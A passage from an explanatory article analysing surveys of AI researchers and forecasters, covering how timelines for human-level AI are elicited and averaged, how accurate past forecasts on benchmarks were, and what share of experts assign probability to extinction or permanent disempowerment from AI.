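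Grace and colleagues got a third estimate by extrapolation. They asked respondents what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, an area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 to cover the rest. The median projection was 19 years. This is too long if progress is speeding up, and 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time there (17% said slower). But each projection covers only one area, and AI could do everything only once the slowest area had reached human level.

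### All tasks or all jobs

The 69-year gap between the 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL is puzzling. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, but respondents in all four rounds gave it a much lower chance.

The inconsistency is between groups that should hold much the same opinions, given random assignment. No single respondent was necessarily inconsistent. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The total is less than the 2,778 who took part, so it may be that nobody answered both.

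Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Their preprint suggests several:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars and other disasters.
- FAOL respondents first had to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go.
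- People may picture physical work when they think of occupations, and desk work when they think of tasks.
- People may have answered when companies would actually automate every job, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The possibility of a disaster that halts science can't account for much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. A one-in-five chance of such a disaster before 2047 would lower a 50% chance of HLMI by that year to about 40%. The FAOL forecast reached only 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so it was most likely far below 40% in 2047. The difficulty of automating physical work doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap either, because respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years.

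The order of the questions may explain the gap better. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will base their date for all jobs on that one, while someone asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks. This would also explain why the two forecasts are only ten years apart at 10% probability but 69 years apart at 50%, if many people think a few last occupations could take a very long time to automate. When asked to name such an occupation, respondents most often chose one in their own field, computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and health care (56).

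Another answer from the same survey casts doubt on the late FAOL date. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. On that view, machines should become better and cheaper than people at every occupation in less than 30 years after HLMI, but the survey's forecasts put FAOL 69 years after it. The comparison is rough, because the 60% is a median answer and the 69 years is the gap between two averaged forecasts.

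A headline that gives only "2047" or "2042" leaves out half of what the researchers answered. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, respondents who compared the two questions would change at least one of the dates, but the data don't show which.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI respondents answer questions about dates in one of two formats, which stays the same throughout the survey. Half are given the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate in how many years the chance of a milestone will reach each one. The other half are given numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimate how likely the milestone is within each period.

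In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were asked to name probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The second format, called fixed-years, also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Formats were assigned at random, so the format must have caused the difference. It would not have done so if respondents had settled forecasts.

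Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally to get 2047. One plausible reason the formats give different answers is that the numbers in a question work as hints. Someone asked to name the year by which there is a 90% chance of human-level AI has to accept that it will almost certainly happen, while someone asked for the chance within ten years may start from a small number and raise it cautiously.

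The two formats gave dates 17 years apart, more than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023. Both rounds used both formats in the same way, so the trend still holds, and the change between rounds is firmer evidence than any of the dates. Müller and Bostrom asked for years at fixed probabilities, so their 2040 to 2050 is best compared with the ESPAI figure of 2040 rather than 2047.

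### From three answers to one date

ESPAI's single dates come from fitting a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three answers but not exactly through them.

Suppose three respondents give these answers, in years from now:

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 3 | 10 | 23 |
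| Respondent B | 8 | 25 | 58 |
| Respondent C | 32 | 100 | 233 |
| Average of the three curves | 6 | 25 | 146 |

After 25 years, A's curve is at 92%, B's at 50% and C's at 7%, which average just under 50%. So the combined forecast reaches 50% at about the same time as that of the middle respondent, B.

The early dates in an averaged forecast mostly reflect whoever expects AI soonest. After six years, A's curve is already at about 26%, which brings the average to 10% even though B and C are both well below that. The late dates depend on C in the same way. The average curve and B's both reach 50% at about 25 years, but the average curve takes 140 years to get from 10% to 90%, while B's takes 50. Taking the median date in each column instead would give 8, 25 and 58 years.

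The 2016 answers about FAOL show the same effect in real data. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives that survey's median answers as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. The typical respondent thus saw a 10% chance by 2066. But the Grace and colleagues preprint reports that the averaged 2016 forecast reached 10% earlier than the 2023 one, so before 2037. A minority who gave early dates must have produced most of this gap. The much-quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may have arisen in a similar way, and it doesn't show that the typical researcher in 2023 saw a 10% chance within four years.

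The fitted curves also produce dates that respondents never gave. If someone in the fixed-years group answers 10% within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50, the fitted curve reaches 50% in a little under 70 years, and that figure goes into the average. A different family of curves, fitted to the same answers, could put the 50% date decades earlier or later.

Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which AI Impacts (2024) published in December of that year, examines choices like these. According to the announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it improves on the earlier analysis in several ways and includes open-source code that lets anyone reanalyze the survey data under other assumptions. The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published in October 2025, still averages gamma curves and gives the same dates, 2047 and 2116.

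### The LEAP panel in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about AGI, using the demanding definition above. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it can't be compared directly with ESPAI's dates. An expert who gave both median answers would see an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it arrives before 2050. That expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40%. It would reach 50% only at a later date, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

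LEAP's experts gave about a 40% chance that AI will excel at non-physical work by 2050, while ESPAI's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do everything, including physical work, by 2042. LEAP's definition is less demanding, so its experts should have given the earlier date. They also answered 16 months later, after seeing stronger systems. Some of the difference may come from LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after the technology arrives. Some may come from comparing medians with averaged curves. LEAP's panelists may also simply expect slower progress than the conference authors ESPAI surveyed. We can't separate these explanations using the figures.

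In earlier LEAP waves, the experts also expected a lot from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%, and the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The heads of the leading AI companies expect far more progress than the median expert. Some academics attribute this to money. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune (2025) that companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off".

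### Whether more of the same will be enough

Forecast dates don't show how researchers think AI will reach human level. One possible route is scaling, which means giving current kinds of models more computing power and data. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about scaling in a study that its president, Francesca Rossi, led between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics, and 475 people took part in an accompanying survey.

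In that survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, zohaibahd reports in *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. The panel's reasons included weak long-term planning, an inability to keep learning after training, and the lack of human-like memory for particular events. The Decoder also reports that 60% thought human-like reasoning would need at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data.

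A researcher can answer that scaling will fail and still expect AGI by 2040, because they expect somebody to find the missing methods before then. The answers also depend on what each respondent counts as a current approach. The panel met while companies were introducing reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. One respondent might call that scaling, and another might call it a new method.

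The 2023 round of ESPAI asked researchers to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it least. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues interpret them in their preprint as evidence against the common story that cheap computing explains nearly all progress. These results suggest that researchers see computing power as one important ingredient among several.

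### The October 2026 poll

The latest survey is a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October 2026. According to Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Two-thirds therefore thought AGI was already here or expected it by about 2031. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

That is much earlier than LEAP's date from a few months before, probably in large part because the definitions differ. Cybernews asked about a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and someone can reasonably think that current systems do that. It is hard to see how anyone could think they meet LEAP's standard, which requires beating the top tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation. The sample is also small and may not represent the field, so the poll is weak evidence that researchers now expect human-level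 AI sooner.

In the poll, 52.4% of respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% said they are enough. The 52.4% is lower than the 76% who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey, but the questions differ, since "current methods" can include much more than added computing power and data. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% think a breakthrough is necessary for superintelligence, which the poll defined as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many fields.

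Some of the answers are inconsistent. Anyone who believes that AGI exists should also believe that current methods are enough to build it. But 23 people said that it exists and only 20 said that current methods are enough, so at least three of the 23 gave another answer about current methods.

Cybernews also asked about AI that speeds up its own development with little human help. About a quarter (26.2%) said this already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. In 2023, ESPAI respondents assessed a related argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was that this had about an even chance of being right, the same as in 2022, although the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between those two rounds.

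## How accurate earlier expert forecasts were

Nobody can yet judge whether forecasts of human-level AI were right. The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Its failure to arrive by then is very little evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance. The same surveys' forecasts for narrower tasks are more useful, because many of their dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 round, argues that these tasks would in time show how reliable the experts were. Respondents expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, by mid-2026.

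### Before there were milestones

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To*, an early attempt to check AI predictions. They examined 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those put the date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those in old predictions that had already failed. The data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

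The database included only remarks that people had chosen to publish, so it may have missed researchers who saw no basis for naming a date. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that working in AI helps anyone predict when it will arrive. It is also the best evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. The ESPAI forecasts don't quite fit the joke, since they put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023.

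### Seven tasks from the ESPAI lists

The table gives seven tasks with a fairly clear outcome, and the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Round | 50% chance by | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | 2016 | 2026 | Met in 2020 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 games |
| Write simple, readable Python code, such as a sorting program | 2016 | About 2024 | Met around 2021 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs from descriptions |
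| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Met by 2023 | GPT-4 got the top mark in an American exam that includes history essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 and 2023 | About 2050 (2016), 2033 at the latest (2023) | Probably met in 2025 | DeepSeek reported 118 of 120 points on the 2024 paper |
| Fine-tune an open language model, given a one-sentence instruction | 2023 | 2028 | Probably met by the end of 2025 | AI systems passed the human baseline on similar engineering tasks |
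| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | 2016 | 2020 | Missed | No program had done it when the date arrived |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2016 | About 2022 | Missed | Respondents in 2023 still placed it in the future |

Two of these verdicts are less certain than the others. The 2024 Putnam problems had been public for almost a year when DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported its model's score on them, so the model may have seen solutions. The verdict on fine-tuning rests on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small model, but the best AI result by the end of 2025 covered only five of the seven problems.

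The judgements on the Atari and Angry Birds forecasts come from *Atari early*, a post by the survey's organisers. It says the website of the annual Angry Birds contest for AI programs cites the survey as a source of pressure to do better. A forecast can therefore affect how hard people work on a task, although in this case their effort wasn't enough.

In later surveys, respondents also predicted future dates for tasks that AI could already do. Grace and colleagues had kept the 2016 tasks in the 2022 and 2023 surveys even if they thought AI had since mastered them. In October 2023, respondents ranked simple Python code and the history essay as the two tasks that AI would manage soonest, although ChatGPT had been doing both for most of a year. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* called the 2022 milestone forecasts "total garbage". The wording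 of the question partly explains the error, since asking in how many years a task will be feasible encourages answers above zero. But many respondents also seem not to have known what existing systems could do outside their own specialty.

### Scoring the whole 2016 list

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) covers all 32 tasks, a better sample than seven picked for their clear outcomes. Levermore judged that AI had managed ten of the 32 by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts' probabilities implied about nine.

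Levermore scored the forecasts individually using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and forecasting 50% for everything always scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. When Levermore shifted all their forecasts to be 1.5 times later, or 1.5 times sooner, the scores were worse, at 0.26 to 0.27. So by early 2023, the 2016 respondents' forecasts had been neither much too late nor much too early overall.

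The score is less impressive as a measure of whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.21. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, which gave 0.31. That seems to show a much bigger advantage for the experts, but he shuffled them only once. Soon afterwards, he changed his verdict on two tasks, which raised the experts' score to 0.21. That increase was about as large as their original lead over the guess that gave every task the same chance.

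His scoring method is also rough. If the experts gave a task a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten, he counted 10% at five and a half years, instead of something in between. Only eight tasks had a forecast of 50% or more by his cut-off date, which is too few to say much about whether tasks the experts gave a 50% chance were achieved about half the time. He thinks AI advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

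### Why the verdicts are hard to agree on

The ESPAI forecasts are hard to check partly because the survey counts a task as "feasible" if a top lab could manage it within a year, even if none tries. A published result shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't show that it isn't, because labs may have tried and failed, succeeded privately or never tried. Levermore counted only public results, and he allowed for the one-year rule by judging the forecasts five and a half years after the survey instead of six and a half. He thinks this probably undercounts what AI could do.

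The wording of the tasks causes more disputes. One task is for AI to explain its moves in any computer game that a machine can play well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". A commenter on Levermore's post argued that AI had already done this, citing a Meta system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained every move until it began making impossible ones. This was one of the two tasks on which Levermore changed his mind.

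Either verdict is defensible. The task requires an explanation that feels complete, so a fluent but false account of why the machine moved its bishop might count. But the task covers "any computer game", and one partial chess game is much narrower than that. A stricter task would have required the explanation to be true, but then judges would have needed a way to check it.

Forecasters can't always tell whether their own forecasts came true either. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% chance that deep learning would bring a certain amount of progress in the game StarCraft, which he defined as a third-place finish or better in an annual contest. The best deep learning program came fourth, so he marked the forecast false, but he noted that it would have been true on another plausible reading.

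The way a question is asked can affect how accurate a forecast turns out to be. In 2016, respondents asked to name a year gave AI a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song within ten years. Those asked for a probability put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. If AI hadn't managed it by 2026, the second group would score better, although both groups came from the same population. Scoring the forecasts would also require someone to judge whether a song that never charted was "good enough" to chart.

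### The tournament's questions about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, avoided much of this by asking about published test scores. Three of its AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

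| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four questions aren't independent, because they all depended on much the same improvement in language models. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four.

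Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual forecaster did no better than simply predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and predicting no change is hard to beat on those, though it would have failed badly on the AI questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

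The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts forecast more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from their knowledge of AI, or from a general tendency to expect more of technology.

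### A LEAP forecast and fifteen problems

The LEAP panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked how well the best AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, because the score used to judge the forecasts can no longer be below 33%. It also warned that the benchmark's problems change over time and that AI may score lower on later sets.

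Another caution, from a comment under the institute's post, is that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. With five successes in 15, a standard 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecasts were too low, but the size of their error is uncertain. They may also have overlooked that the question counts the best score by any model on any set, so lucky runs on small sets can raise the result.

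In February 2026, the median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The forecast remains open because it requires AI to beat them. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complains that the institute's summary of the LEAP survey wave differs greatly from the full report.

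### Where progress was slower than forecast

Forecasters in the tournament and LEAP tended to underestimate AI, but a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives a more mixed picture. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the AI Digest survey's median answers with the outcomes.

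| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
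| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted about three times as much public concern as there turned out to be, and about half the actual revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, their usual assumption that revenue would double or triple each year would have led to a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

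Forecasters may have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified more because of flaws in the test than because they misjudged AI. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which models often failed. At least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). A model that hadn't seen the answers in training could hardly have scored much above 84%, so the 88% forecast was probably out of reach however good the models became.

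Forecasters first underestimated and then overestimated AI progress on the MATH benchmark. In 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of its problems, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts that put the best score at 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* that the first year's result was at the far high end of what the forecasters thought possible, and that the experts he talked to had also expected less. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus later overestimated the 2023 score. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, their median forecast was 76.3%, while the actual score was 69.6%, below even their lower quartile.

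These examples suggest that forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in text, code and mathematics, and overestimated it in robotics. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 missed the jump in language models. Those made around the start of 2025, after that jump, were much closer, but they also came from a different group and looked only a year ahead.

### From benchmarks to larger questions

Experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks, so there is reason to expect AI to gain similar skills sooner than the median expert forecasts. This is weaker evidence that HLMI will arrive sooner than forecast, because HLMI also requires robots and reliable work over long periods. In those areas, forecasts have been too early or few people have checked them. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected it later. A better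 test will come in 2030. Experts in the tournament gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a 1% chance.

Forecasts of human extinction have no track record. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

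Waiting will do very little to show which forecasts of extinction from AI are accurate. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a century and another gives 1%. If the century passes without extinction, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so a hundred years of evidence would favour the second by only 1.1 to 1. If humans do go extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Benchmark results can still affect a risk estimate indirectly. If someone thinks AI is safe this century because it will remain weak, the record on language models counts against that reasoning. But no benchmark in this record tests whether people will keep control of powerful AI, which is what someone who expects it soon and still thinks the risk is low may be relying on.

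## How likely experts think a severe outcome is

Surveys of AI experts have included forecasts of extremely bad outcomes since 2012, though nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast of human extinction. Readers often compare the results directly, even though the organisers asked about events of very different severity.

### A scale of outcomes

Most of the published figures concern one of these outcomes:

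- A million deaths, or 100 billion dollars in losses. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues count either as a catastrophe, along with some harms that are hard to price.
- A tenth of humanity killed, or about 800 million people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this threshold for a catastrophe.
- Extinction. The tournament's organisers defined it as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.
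- Permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose power over their own future for good. ESPAI's extinction questions combine this with extinction.

Any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a million people, so a consistent forecaster can't give larger disasters higher probabilities than smaller ones. For example, a researcher might put the chance that AI kills at least a million people this century at 15%, at least a tenth of humanity at 4%, and everyone at 1%. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures as the researcher's "chance of an AI catastrophe".

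The steps are also far apart. COVID-19 had killed a million people by September 2020. A tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many, and no war or pandemic of the past hundred years has killed that large a share of the world's population.

Disempowerment can't be measured in deaths. It could mean that AI systems make every important decision while people live comfortably, or that the survivors live badly and can't do anything about it. ESPAI counts disempowerment only if it is as permanent and severe as extinction. Most respondents would presumably exclude the comfortable version, but each has to decide. A median of 5% for extinction and disempowerment combined could be mostly one or mostly the other, and the answers don't show which.

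When the 2023 ESPAI results came out in January 2024, many headlines were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, Scientific American reports. But the question also covered the disempowerment of humanity, and the 5% was the median of widely scattered answers. A more accurate headline would have been that half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5% or more.

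Surveys also cover effects that don't belong on this scale. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years and its effects on people's ability to make difficult decisions and form relationships. Someone can be pessimistic about all of these and still think a disaster is very unlikely.

### ESPAI's four questions

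In ESPAI, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. These range from "extremely good", such as a rapid increase in human flourishing, through good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance, to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The three extinction questions don't assume HLMI, and each went to a separate group of respondents in 2023. The general question is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control question specifies a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question, which AI Impacts first asked in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

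The table gives results from the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds by Grace and colleagues. For the long-run question, it shows the probability of an extremely bad effect.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
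| 100-year | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(One sentence in the paper describes the last column as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right for the control question, because its median would then be above 10%.)

The control question produced the highest answers, though it should have produced the lowest, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, and naming a mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine. The difference in medians also makes the gap look larger than it is. The share of people who gave a probability of 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the control question than for the general one, but that was enough to take it past half.

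The 100-year limit lowered the share who gave 10% or more only slightly, from 47% to 41%, which suggests that respondents expect most of the danger to fall within the next century. This fits their combined forecast, which put HLMI in 2047.

In 2023, the mean answer was 16.2% for the general question but only 9% for the long-run question, although the medians were the same. Respondents to the long-run question had to divide 100% among five effects, and someone who thinks AI will take power from people without killing them may have put some of that probability under "on balance bad".

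Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run effect fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period, so respondents expected it much sooner but didn't expect it to do more harm. The results from the extinction questions are too imprecise to confirm the fall. Fewer than 170 people answered each version in 2022, so the share giving 10% or more could be off by about eight points either way.

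The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. More thought should improve an estimate, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about a danger because it already worries them.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts sums up the 2024 results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to published accounts of that round, the 1,489 answers on the probability of extinction or comparable disempowerment had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

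Those 1,489 answers come from 94% of the 1,580 respondents. In 2023, only the three extinction questions combined reached such a large share of respondents. The 2024 figure must therefore either pool several versions of the question or come from a version that nearly everyone received, so it may not be directly comparable with the 5% median for the general question in 2023.

The share of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more is a better comparison than the median. It was 47% in 2023, both on the general question and for the three questions pooled. According to Portfolio's report, it was 51% in 2024. That rise of about four points is slightly more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. The median rose from 5% to 10% because the share crossed one half and few answers lie between 5% and 10%, since people like round numbers.

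The mean estimate rose from 16.2% to 18%, if the general question is the right comparison, so a headline saying that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled would be misleading. The spread of the answers is more striking. About 370 people put the chance at 1% or less, and about as many put it at 25% or more, though both groups had published at the same leading AI venues.

### Hope and fear in the same answers

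In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good long-run effects from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad effect, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

To see how this can be consistent, take a researcher who answers 25% extremely good, 35% on balance good, 20% neutral, 12% on balance bad and 8% extremely bad. This researcher is an optimist, because good effects total 60% and bad ones 20%, but still sees an 8% chance of something like human extinction. The survey measures which effects researchers think are more likely, not whether they find the odds acceptable, so a person could give these answers and still want all work on such machines to stop.

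More than half of the survey respondents who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad effect were optimists. Overall, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, and the 48% of optimists who did so make up about a third of all respondents. Dividing AI researchers into those who expect great benefits and those who fear extinction would therefore misclassify many of them.

Hope has declined more than fear has grown. In 2016, the median probability of an extremely good effect was 20%, four times the median for an extremely bad one. By 2022, it had fallen to 10%, where it stayed in 2023, while the median for an extremely bad effect was 5% in all three rounds. (The medians for the five effects needn't add up to 100%. For academics in 2023, they were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which makes 75%, because each median can come from a different person.)

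Many of the same researchers think people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstandings of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far this was true, 44% said "to a large extent" and 11% said "almost entirely". Grace and colleagues didn't specify whose concerns they meant, so a respondent may have been thinking of fears inspired by films about robots and still see a serious danger of a different kind.

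Respondents also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserve over the next thirty years. Most of them are less severe than extinction. The largest shares said "substantial" or "extreme" concern for these:

| Development | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
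| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

For each of the 11 scenarios, at least 30% of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted, and 47% thought so about a world in which nearly full automation leaves most people economically powerless. The ratings don't measure how likely the scenarios are. A respondent might rate engineered viruses highly because they expect an attack, or because an attack would be terrible even if it is very unlikely.

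### Other surveys of researchers

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 also had five bands, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and its respondents were also told to assume that human-level machines would exist. The mean answer was 18% for the worst band and 13% for "on balance bad", together nearly a one-in-three chance of a bad result. The mean for the worst band was 8% among the 29 respondents from the hundred most-cited authors and 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The closest ESPAI figures are the means on the long-run question, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, although Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was easier to meet.

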